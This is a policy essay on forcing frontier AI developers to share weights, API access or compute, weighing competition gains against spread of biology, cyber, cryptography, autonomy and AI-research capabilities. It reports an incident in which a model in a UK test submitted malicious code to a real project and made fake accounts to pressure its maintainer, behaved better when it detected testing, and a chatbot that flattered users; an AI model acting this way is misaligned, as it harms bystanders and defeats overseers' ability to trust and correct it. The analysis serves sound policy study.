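# Forced Sharing of Frontier AI and the Spread of Dangerous Capabilities

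## What forced sharing of frontier AI means and how its cost is judged

Forced diffusion is a legal duty on a leading AI developer, or on an owner of computing power, to share models, access or computing power with others. The duty would fall on an incumbent, meaning the firm that already leads the market, and would concern frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability at the time. Supporters see it as a remedy for a lead that rivals cannot close. Critics answer that criminals who get hold of a shared model can use it as well as rivals can, and that the strongest models have abilities in biology and computer security that could do serious harm.

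A duty to share would create more or less competition, and allow more or less misuse, depending on what the incumbent has to hand over. A frontier model has several parts, and a government could order a firm to share only one of them.

### The parts of a frontier model

Engineers write code that defines a model's structure and how it is trained. They run that code on a very large body of data, much of it text, using compute, which is the chips and data-center capacity needed to train and run a model. Training repeatedly adjusts a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicts the data well. Anyone with the weights, some fairly simple software, and enough chips can run the model and alter it.

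Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) extend this list of four parts in *Unbundling AI Openness* to include the system prompts (standing instructions that a developer places ahead of each user's own), the controls and records of the running service, and the people who do the work. They argue that each part can be more or less open independently of the others, and that different companies often control different parts. In their view, policymakers in Washington and Brussels have treated openness as all or nothing, and have usually considered only the weights.

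Weights are the easiest part to pass on. A model is open-weight when its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. According to an early overview of the debate by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, a recipient can then run the model on its own machines and fine-tune it (train it further on the recipient's own data) without the great expense of training a model from scratch. But the weights alone don't enable the recipient to repeat the original training, because replicating a model usually takes nearly all of its components and knowledge of how the developer built it. Many recipients also lack the data and chips to fine-tune a large model at scale.

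Code and data would bring a rival closer to building a successor model, if it could pay for the compute. Compute can be shared without sharing a model. It is also the only part that sharing uses up, because chip time given to one firm is unavailable to others, whereas a file of weights can be copied without losing the original. A developer can also keep every part to itself and still sell the use of its model by answering requests that customers send to its servers. The industry calls this API access, after the "application programming interface" through which one program sends requests to another.

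### Why some people want leads to stay temporary

Much of the case for forced sharing is ordinary competition policy. Corrigan (2025), in *AI Monopolies Are Coming. Now's the Time to Stop Them*, argued that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft control the computing infrastructure and sales channels that AI startups need, and that a concentrated industry would be less innovative and harder to regulate. Corrigan's main example was DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that found more efficient methods while under US economic controls. Corrigan suggested that a less concentrated American industry might have found those methods first. That is conjecture, and the example also supports the opposite conclusion, since DeepSeek surprised the leading companies without any law forcing them to share.

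A different argument for keeping leads temporary is specific to AI. AI now does part of the research that produces its successor, so a developer with the best model also gets a better researcher, whereas a carmaker with the best car doesn't get a better car designer. The developer can use its strongest model internally, before any customer sees it, to write code, run experiments and find errors. If that speeds up the work, the next model arrives sooner and is a better research assistant than the last. A rival with a weaker assistant then falls further behind, even if its staff and chips are just as good. People who find this persuasive think such a lead could grow too fast for ordinary competition, or an antitrust case that takes years, to close it.

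The argument depends on the leader speeding up more than its rivals do, since otherwise its lead doesn't grow. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and its own AI doubles its pace, while its rival continues at the old pace. After a year, the leader has done two years' worth of work at the old pace and the rival has done one, so the gap has grown from six months to eighteen. If the rival's tools double its pace as well, the gap stays at six months' worth of work at the old pace, which the rival can now do in three months.

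OpenAI estimated that in October its AI agents completed, unaided, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). That same month, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work.

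Both findings call for caution. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of its result may reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI also warned that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck and compute limits progress too. A few weeks after the October report, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different view in an interview. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

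The closest outside look at a leading developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The 1.9 estimate is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks and dropping to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other labs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive" extrapolation gives superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

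Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". So the company believes that part of its advantage lies in methods, which a duty to hand over weights would not transfer.

Nobody has yet published a good measure of the difference in speed between firms, which the arithmetic above depends on. The record up to 2025 is reassuring. Nobel and colleagues observed that open models often trailed closed ones by less than six months, even without forced diffusion. The argument for temporary leads is therefore a warning about a change that may be under way, and it supports having a remedy ready more clearly than using one now.

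### Four remedies, and what the law compels today

A government that wanted to force diffusion could do it in four main ways:

- Under weight release, the incumbent publishes its model weights or hands them to rivals, who then run and alter the model themselves.
- Under API access, the incumbent keeps the weights and lets rivals send requests to its servers, perhaps with neutrality rules that forbid it to favor its own products.
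- Under structured access, the incumbent opens the model, or certain functions of it, to vetted users for set purposes, and monitors what they do.
- Under compute sharing, the owner of chips and data centers gives others the capacity to train or run models of their own.

Neither US federal law nor the EU AI Act, the broadest AI statute in force, compels a developer to share the weights of a frontier model. There is no well-known example of such a duty elsewhere, though a country-by-country survey of the law might find one. The EU Act instead encourages sharing. As Nobel and colleagues describe it, the Act gives lighter treatment to models whose weights, architecture and data-usage information are public. This incentive is weak at the frontier because the lighter treatment does not extend to models with "systemic risk", a class meant for the most capable ones.

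General competition law goes further than AI law because it lets courts and regulators order a dominant firm to deal with its rivals. The nearest precedents are the US judgment on Google's search monopoly and the European Commission's decisions on Google, none of which requires the company to hand over frontier weights. Other measures are still proposals. Corrigan lists interoperability among cloud providers, a public cloud, limits on firms that favor their own products, and data portability rules. Two of these concern compute, and none would require a developer to release a model.

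The effect on investment may be part of the reason for this caution. CSET noted that customers may use an open model instead of paying for a closed one, which cuts developers' revenue and discourages spending on expensive research. A developer that opens a model voluntarily has decided that it can bear this loss, but a legal duty to share takes away that choice. An incumbent that expects to have to share every model that gets too far ahead has less reason to build one.

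### Contestability

The benefit of a remedy is the contestability it adds, meaning how readily rivals can challenge the leader with a substitute that the leader cannot switch off. The term comes from economics, where William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued in the early 1980s that even a monopolist has to keep its prices down if newcomers can enter and leave its market cheaply. Three questions make the idea concrete for AI.

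*Can a rival sell a substitute?* A small company that builds a legal research assistant on an incumbent's model, through the API, can compete with the incumbent's own legal product. But it can't compete with the underlying model, because every sale it makes is also a sale for the incumbent.

Whether a recipient can improve the model depends on what is shared. CSET explained that the original developer of a closed model prohibits, mediates or oversees any change to its basic functions. If the legal company had the weights, it could retrain the model on case law and sell the result. But it would still be building on the old model after the incumbent finished a successor, unless the duty to share covered new models as well.

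*Can the supplier cut off access?* An incumbent that runs the model on its own servers can close a customer's account, or have much the same effect by raising prices or slowing the service. It can't do this to a company that runs its own copy, although that company's cloud provider might be able to.

A remedy can do well on one question and badly on another. If hundreds of products were built on a single API, customers would have plenty of choice between sellers, but every seller would depend on one firm, and a count of competitors would not show that dependence.

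### Marginal risk

The harm that someone might do with a shared model counts against sharing it only to the extent that the release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. This added risk is called marginal risk. If a search engine and an older free model already give a would-be attacker the same help, releasing one more model adds little risk.

This test came into US policy through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. An executive order of October 2023 gave the department 270 days to report on models with widely available weights, and the NTIA published its report in July 2024. The NTIA compared the risks and benefits of open weights with those of closed models and other existing technology, as academic researchers had already proposed. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting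 open weights at that time, and advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. Nobel and colleagues call the report the most thorough policy document on openness, but object that it deals almost entirely with weights. The report's method remains useful, but its conclusion was about the models of 2024, which were far weaker than those of 2026.

The NTIA asked whether the government should stop developers from releasing models they wanted to release. Under forced diffusion, the government would instead order a release that the developer does not want, and would share responsibility for what followed. The marginal risk also depends heavily on the size of the developer's lead. When open models are a few months behind the frontier, a forced release mostly speeds up the spread of abilities that would have spread anyway. The risk is greatest when the incumbent is years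 ahead, because nothing comparable is in circulation, but that is also when the competition case for sharing is strongest.

Each release also raises the baseline of what people can already do, so the next release looks safer by comparison. Ten releases could each pass the test and together add a danger that no regulator would have approved in one step. A regulator can guard against this by comparing each release with what people could do on a fixed date, as well as with the latest model.

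### Separability and revocability

Two properties of the thing shared do much to determine how large the marginal risk is and how long it lasts.

Separability is how far a dangerous ability can be withheld while the commercially useful abilities are shared. A kitchen knife has very little separability, because an edge that cuts meat can also cut a person. If an AI's useful and dangerous abilities can be separated, a regulator can order the incumbent to share only the useful ones. Otherwise, it has to order the sharing of both or neither. Separability also depends on the form of sharing. A developer can filter dangerous requests on its own servers, but someone who holds the weights can remove the built-in safety features.

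Revocability is whether access can be withdrawn after harm is discovered, and who can withdraw it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies others have made. CSET pointed out that nobody can then close the model again or effectively contain it. A provider can cut off access to an API or compute, although this does not undo what a user has already learned or built.

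Safety and competition conflict most directly over who can withdraw access. A supplier that can cut off a dangerous user within minutes can do the same to a successful rival and cite safety as the reason. A law could leave the decision to a court or regulator and require the supplier to produce evidence of harm first. This would better protect rivals, but a dangerous user would keep access until the ruling.

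## Which capabilities become dangerous when they spread

Most of what a frontier model can do is harmless no matter who uses it. The case against forced sharing rests on a few exceptions in biology, computer security ("cyber"), and autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. In these areas a model may give its user uplift, an increase in the ability to do harm. How much that uplift matters depends on what else an attacker needs, how fast defenders can respond, and how easily the dangerous ability can be separated from harmless ones.

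Developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026). No such attack has happened yet, so the evidence comes mainly from tests.

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed evaluations of dangerous capabilities. In June 2026 it released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is available to the public and has safeguards that screen requests in risky fields. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights with some of those safeguards lifted, and was at first available only to partners in Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that defend critical software. Anthropic described its tests in the model's system card, a document that developers publish alongside a new model.

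### Help with biological weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, one for known weapons (CB-1) and one for novel weapons (CB-2). A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it with potentially catastrophic results. It crosses CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading experts whose skills are now the main barrier to developing novel weapons.

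Anthropic said it was hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold for known weapons, and chose to treat it as though it had. The model gave specific, actionable information that would save even experts substantial time. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially raise the team's chances of success.

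The strongest evidence for the higher threshold came from a defensive exercise. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using AI, and asked the pairs to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant pathology, and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The pairs had 16 hours to produce plans that expert graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

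Six pairs is a small sample, and nobody tested the plans. Other tests were less alarming. Five three-person teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. The model helped least with acquiring and producing the agent, the steps that need materials and a laboratory. Experts also reported that the model rarely produced original ideas, favored needlessly complicated designs, and often went ahead with a request after identifying a scientific flaw in it.

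These results suggest that AI helps people more when they have more expertise. Anthropic's chemistry testers found that the model was more useful to users who already knew more. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a similar pattern in biological design software, where AI agents let more people run the tools and let experts test far more designs than before. So a regulator deciding who may receive a shared model has to consider both the many novices, who are each unlikely to succeed, and the few hostile experts, who gain more from the model.

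Little had changed by September, when Anthropic judged the successor model, Mythos 5.1, to be over the threshold for known weapons but short of the one for novel weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had revised the novel-weapons threshold in the meantime. The developer sets these thresholds and can change them, which matters if a law ever makes a duty to share depend on whether a model crosses one.

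### Trials with novices

The best way to measure uplift is to give some people AI, give others only the internet, and compare what they achieve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, 77 to AI plus the internet and 76 to the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on their own on tasks modeled on the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The AI group could use the leading models of the time, with the developers' safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests) turned off.

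Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters, so it doesn't show that AI didn't help, though it is often read that way. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

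Five people in the internet group completed the core sequence with almost no experience and no AI, so the marginal risk from AI must be measured against a baseline above zero. But they had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a criminal would have to obtain without attracting notice.

One explanation for why the AI helped so little is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain only by doing something with their hands. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this explanation by reviewing the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. They looked at one task that begins with planning on a computer and ends with lab work. Of the 60 people in the AI group who had requested materials for it, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. But many had also requested wrong ones, and then used those.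 Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

So bad planning, often based on bad advice from the AI, stopped more people than the original figures implied. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so repeating the trial today might show more uplift. But the 41% is probably too high as a forecast, because the people who worked out the right plan in 2025, most of whom still failed, may also have been better than average in the laboratory.

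Tests on a computer show much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so the comparison favors the novices. The AI models often did better alone than novices using them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so in mid-2025 a duty to offer access through an API would not have kept such information from determined users.

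The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. In internal studies, the institute also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that models were better than PhD-level experts at working out why an experiment had failed.

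Biosecurity researchers disagree about how long laboratory work will remain an obstacle. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that inexperience is therefore a poor safeguard. By contrast, Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which AI helped researchers less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

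Automation could make hands-on skill less important. Scientists in Shanghai have built a laboratory in which AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments. But Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built, stocked and repaired the laboratory, and that it did not handle living cells. For now, an attacker still needs materials, equipment, some skill, and time to fail without being caught. AI has reduced the need for knowledge much more than the need for these.

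### Why biological defense is slow

Developing and delivering a vaccine takes several steps, and AI models can speed up most of them only a little. Doctors must notice the outbreak and identify its cause. Scientists must design a vaccine, test it in people, manufacture it in bulk and get it to everyone who needs it. The trials are slow because researchers have to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond, and then for enough volunteers to be exposed to the disease.

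COVID-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and researchers designed one of the main vaccines within days. Western regulators first authorized a fully tested vaccine in December. At the end of 2021, about half the world's population had still not completed a first course. AI helps most with design, which was already the quickest step.

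An attacker doesn't have to run trials or supply a population, as defenders do, because a contagious disease spreads by itself. The attacker also chooses the disease, while defenders must prepare for many. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in the company's July 2026 statement on open-weight models. He worried that capable models might quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons, whereas defense would take years in the best case. He was replying to an open letter from technology companies in support of open-weight models, and doubted its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted testing before release to settle the question.

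Some defenses can be in place before an attack, which weakens Amodei's argument. Better ventilation and stocks of good masks work against many airborne diseases. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders, although Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could sometimes, but not reliably, design around parts of that screening. These measures depend more on money and organization than on a frontier model, so sharing the model would do little to speed them up.

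An incumbent could withhold the riskiest biology from its model's users without affecting most businesses. Knowledge that helps someone make a virus more harmful overlaps heavily with knowledge that helps someone else design a vaccine, but few customers need either. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its safeguards sent requests flagged as risky to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions, and some of those requests were harmless. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

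A developer that runs the model itself can filter out dangerous biology capabilities without much loss to most customers. Drug companies and medical researchers lose much more, because they need the abilities that the filter removes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a way for them to apply for the less restricted version.

A developer that runs the model itself can also see some of the misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. If those scientists had held a copy of the weights, the company could not have noticed or stopped them. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5 system card that a determined, well-resourced state had a significant chance of reaching the model's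 unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. If the company were required to publish the weights, such a state would not need to steal them.

### Why one cyber skill serves attackers and defenders

Software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider read data or take control of a machine. An attacker who wants to break in and a defender who wants to prevent it both have to find such a flaw, which takes the same skill of reading a large body of code closely and noticing what its programmers missed. The attacker then has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, while the defender has to write a patch, a correction to the software.

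When it was released, Mythos 5 was the strongest model Anthropic had tested on skills such as writing exploits. Anthropic (2026) reported that it scored far above the company's best generally available model at the time, but only modestly above Mythos Preview, its restricted predecessor.

Apart from the model, a cyber attacker needs less than a biological attacker does. A cyber attacker doesn't have to equip a laboratory and can try again within minutes of a failure. The attacker still needs a reachable target with an unpatched flaw, a way to avoid detection, and usually a way to profit from the intrusion. Large operations also need servers and people.

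Defenders have advantages here too. They can search their own source code for flaws before they release the software, while outsiders often can't see that code. They can also fix a flaw permanently. A company that runs its software on its own servers can patch it for every customer at once, and browsers and phones install updates more or less automatically. But a hospital scanner or a factory controller may run old software for years because its owner can't easily turn it off or its maker has gone out of business.

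Patching protects most users if they install the fix before attackers have a working exploit. Suppose a software maker needs four weeks to write a patch and its customers take up to six more to install it. If attackers get the model on the same day as the software maker and need two weeks to build an exploit, the slowest customers are exposed for eight weeks. If the software maker had received the model eight weeks earlier, those customers would have installed the patch in time, but no head start protects a device that nobody updates.

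Timing therefore matters more in cyber than in biology. A law that made an incumbent share a new model with everyone on launch day would remove the defenders' head start. A delay of two or three months would preserve much of it, and a rival that is years behind would lose little by waiting. The delay would also have to apply to the incumbent's own general release, since attackers could otherwise use the incumbent's product.

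The dangerous part of the skill is hard to isolate. A regulator might let everybody use a model to find flaws but restrict the writing of exploits. Anthropic does something similar with Mythos 5.1 and its public counterpart, letting users at every level of access search source code for flaws, which is what ordinary programmers need. But a person who knows exactly where a flaw is has already done much of an attacker's work, and defenders often write a harmless exploit to show that a flaw is serious enough to fix. Filters on a developer's servers can enforce the restriction fairly well. Anthropic judged that breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible. Sharing only the ability to find flaws would still leave security companies, which test their clients' defenses by attacking them, without what they need to compete.

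### Cryptography, where repairs can take years

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. A flaw in a cryptographic method is worse than a flaw in one program, because thousands of programs may rely on the same method.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a file and whether anyone has altered it. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, and it had come through two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved the strength of its keys. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the number of bits reduces the work to its square root. An attack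 that would have taken a trillion steps, for example, would take a million.

The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to use, which a large criminal group or almost any government could afford. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the repair was quick and the model's work in effect served as a review of the design before the method could do any damage.

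A method already in wide use takes far longer to replace. In 2005, researchers published a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method for checking that data is unaltered. The major browsers didn't stop accepting website certificates based on it until 2017. During such a changeover, anyone who knows of the weakness and has the means to exploit it can attack systems that still use the old method.

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which gathers intelligence for the US government and helps protect its systems, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026), the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In their *Joint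 statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated December 5, they announced no pause. They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public and said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, objected to slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she supported careful disclosure but argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others are likely to find the same weaknesses soon, a pause mainly delays the people who would design the replacements.

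Her argument is strongest when rivals are close behind. With a comparable model, somebody else could probably have repeated the HAWK result for a similar sum. If the leading companies are well ahead, secrecy gives the world some time to replace a broken method before attackers learn of it, but only if its maintainers know they must act. Forced diffusion would shorten that time. A government could keep a particular finding secret and still order the release of the model that produced it, and recipients could then look for the same weakness themselves.

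### Models that act on their own

In biology and cyber, the danger comes from people who want to do harm. Autonomy adds the risk that a model does harm nobody asked for. Anthropic's system card associates this risk with AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue goals and conceal what they are doing. The company judged the risk from Mythos 5 to be very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. It noted that the model occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to reach a goal a user had set. In September, after incidents during cyber tests, Anthropic raised its assessment of this kind of risk from very low to low.

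In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No harm resulted, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

The institute then replayed the scenario to see what would have prevented the attack. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely, even though the model often said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, so their better behavior may partly be a response to being tested. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

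The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. Ordinary customers don't get the model in that state, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a public product would behave this way. It is more relevant to what might happen if many organizations ran a frontier model on their own machines, because each could choose its own safeguards and some would choose none. The model reached a stranger's project even though an expert public body was running the test.

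A careless operator can cause this kind of harm without any attacker, if the model has an internet connection and permission to act, and nobody is watching closely. Defenders who control the servers can respond very quickly by stopping the model and cancelling its passwords, but they have much more trouble with a model that runs somewhere they can't reach. Transformer reported that the same UK institute also found rapid increases in models' ability to copy themselves to other machines.

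Sharing one model widely could also spread its faults. Anthropic's system card considers whether a publicly released model might undermine research at other AI developers that use it. If every rival had to build its next system with the incumbent's model, a hidden fault in that model could affect them all at once. Competition normally offers some protection, because rivals that train separate models are less likely to share the same faults.

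A filter cannot separate the useful and harmful parts of autonomy by subject, as it can with virology. Customers pay for agents that keep going through a long task, work around obstacles and use other software without asking for help. Mythos 5 used the same abilities in the July incident. An operator can restrict an agent's permissions, but those restrictions are part of the operator's system and do not carry over when the model is shared.

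### Models that speed up AI research

A model that speeds up AI research can also be hazardous, even when it does exactly what its users want. Anthropic assesses this risk separately. It is concerned about AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields such as weapons, robotics and AI itself, where rapid progress could upset the balance of power between countries.

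Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 had not reached this point. Its staff had used the model extensively, and the model did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. The company also saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress attributable to AI. METR's October estimate of 1.9 is close to that, but METR credited AI with only part of the increase. In August, Anthropic revised the threshold for this risk too.

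There is now some direct evidence that researchers work faster with a better model. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes AI models. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

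This pilot tested a single task that suits AI well, because participants could immediately measure whether a change had worked. Research also involves choosing what to try and waiting for large experiments to finish, so the advantage of a better model across a whole laboratory is probably smaller than 1.8.

The ability to help develop AI, which gives the incumbent its lead, is also dangerous when it spreads, because it would help every recipient build more powerful systems sooner, including any that take fewer precautions than the incumbent. Anthropic gives this as a reason for screening out some requests to Fable 5 for help with frontier AI development.

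Few people could use the ability fully. Training a frontier model costs so much that the recipients who could build a dangerous successor are mostly governments and well-funded companies. Smaller projects need far less money. METR's participants, for example, were working on fine-tuning, which can also specialize an existing model for biology or remove its refusals. There is also no quick defense against a rival's faster research. Governments can restrict chips or negotiate limits, but both take years, and neither removes knowledge of a better training method.

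AI research is the hardest of these capabilities to separate from ordinary commercial use. It consists largely of programming, mathematics, designing experiments and finding out why something failed, and businesses buy frontier models to do the same things. A developer can block a request to build a system for training a giant model, but it can't easily block the hundreds of smaller requests that make up the same project without also refusing legitimate requests from ordinary software companies.

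Even a perfect filter would defeat the purpose of sharing. Suppose a regulator gave the rival in the earlier example a version of the leader's model that was excellent at everything except AI research. The rival could sell better products, but its research would be no faster, and the gap would still grow from six months to eighteen. To stop the gap from growing, the shared model would have to speed up the rival's research, but it would then do the same for everyone else who received it.

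A government can accept such a filter if it only wants more choice and lower prices in AI products. If it wants to close a self-reinforcing lead, it cannot accept the filter and would have to limit the hazard by choosing who gets the model and how much compute they have to run it.

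## Releasing model weights

Publishing a frontier model's weights gives rivals more independence than any other form of sharing, but it also gives the model to everyone else. A government could instead order a narrower release, in which the incumbent licenses its weights to a few rivals. No government is known to have ordered either, so the evidence comes from developers that publish weights by choice, the strongest of which are now Chinese.

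### What rivals gain as a release spreads

A release begins when the developer uploads the weights with a licence that sets out what recipients may do. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched its model Kimi K3 as an online service on July 16, 2026. On July 27 it uploaded the full weights to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Once the weights are uploaded, copying them costs almost nothing. People download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a much smaller open-weight model, more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

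A copy of a model's weights is useful only to someone who can run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, roughly the number of its weights, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* At one byte each, the weights fill 2.8 terabytes, so a recipient needs at least 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each to hold them. More compact storage can roughly halve that number. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so most individuals and many startups can't afford enough of them.

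Cloud companies get around this problem for smaller firms. A host loads the weights onto its own chips and sells access by the request, as the original developer does. Several hosts can sell the same model, so they compete on price and reliability. A customer dissatisfied with one host can move to another without changing models. Kimi K3 was cheap even before anyone else could host it. At launch it cost 40% less than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and ranked above it in a comparison of text answers, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

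Companies with good data of their own can train the model on that data and sell something the incumbent doesn't offer. Even strong developers build on each other's weights. In January 2025, DeepSeek published versions of its R1 model built on weights from Meta and Alibaba. A company without unusual data, or without engineers who know how to train a large model, ends up selling much the same thing as every other host.

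A company that builds a product on released weights also has to find customers. In the summer of 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that businesses were still paying premium prices for Anthropic's models despite a backlash over cost and restrictions. So a cheaper substitute that nobody can switch off puts pressure on the incumbent, but many customers stay.

A rival that has one model's weights still can't train the next one. When the incumbent releases a successor, the rival falls behind again unless the duty to share covers that model too.

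Publishing the weights could still slow a compounding lead. In the earlier example, the leader doubled its pace of research by using its own AI. A rival with the weights could use the same model, with no filter on AI research, and the gap could stop growing if the rival had enough chips to run it on a similar scale. But the leader may use a stronger model internally than any it sells, and a duty to publish only models on sale would leave that advantage intact. Extending the duty to internal models could force the developer to publish a system it had not finished testing.

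Rivals today depend on the willingness of a few companies to keep publishing model weights. Hosts that paid nothing for training can undercut these companies on price. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, judged it uncertain whether Chinese developers' business models for open weights would last. The Chinese government might also restrict releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that observers have predicted this since January 2025, but the releases have continued. If they stopped, rivals would lose their main independent substitutes, and the case for forced release would be stronger.

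### What the developer and the government lose

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way.

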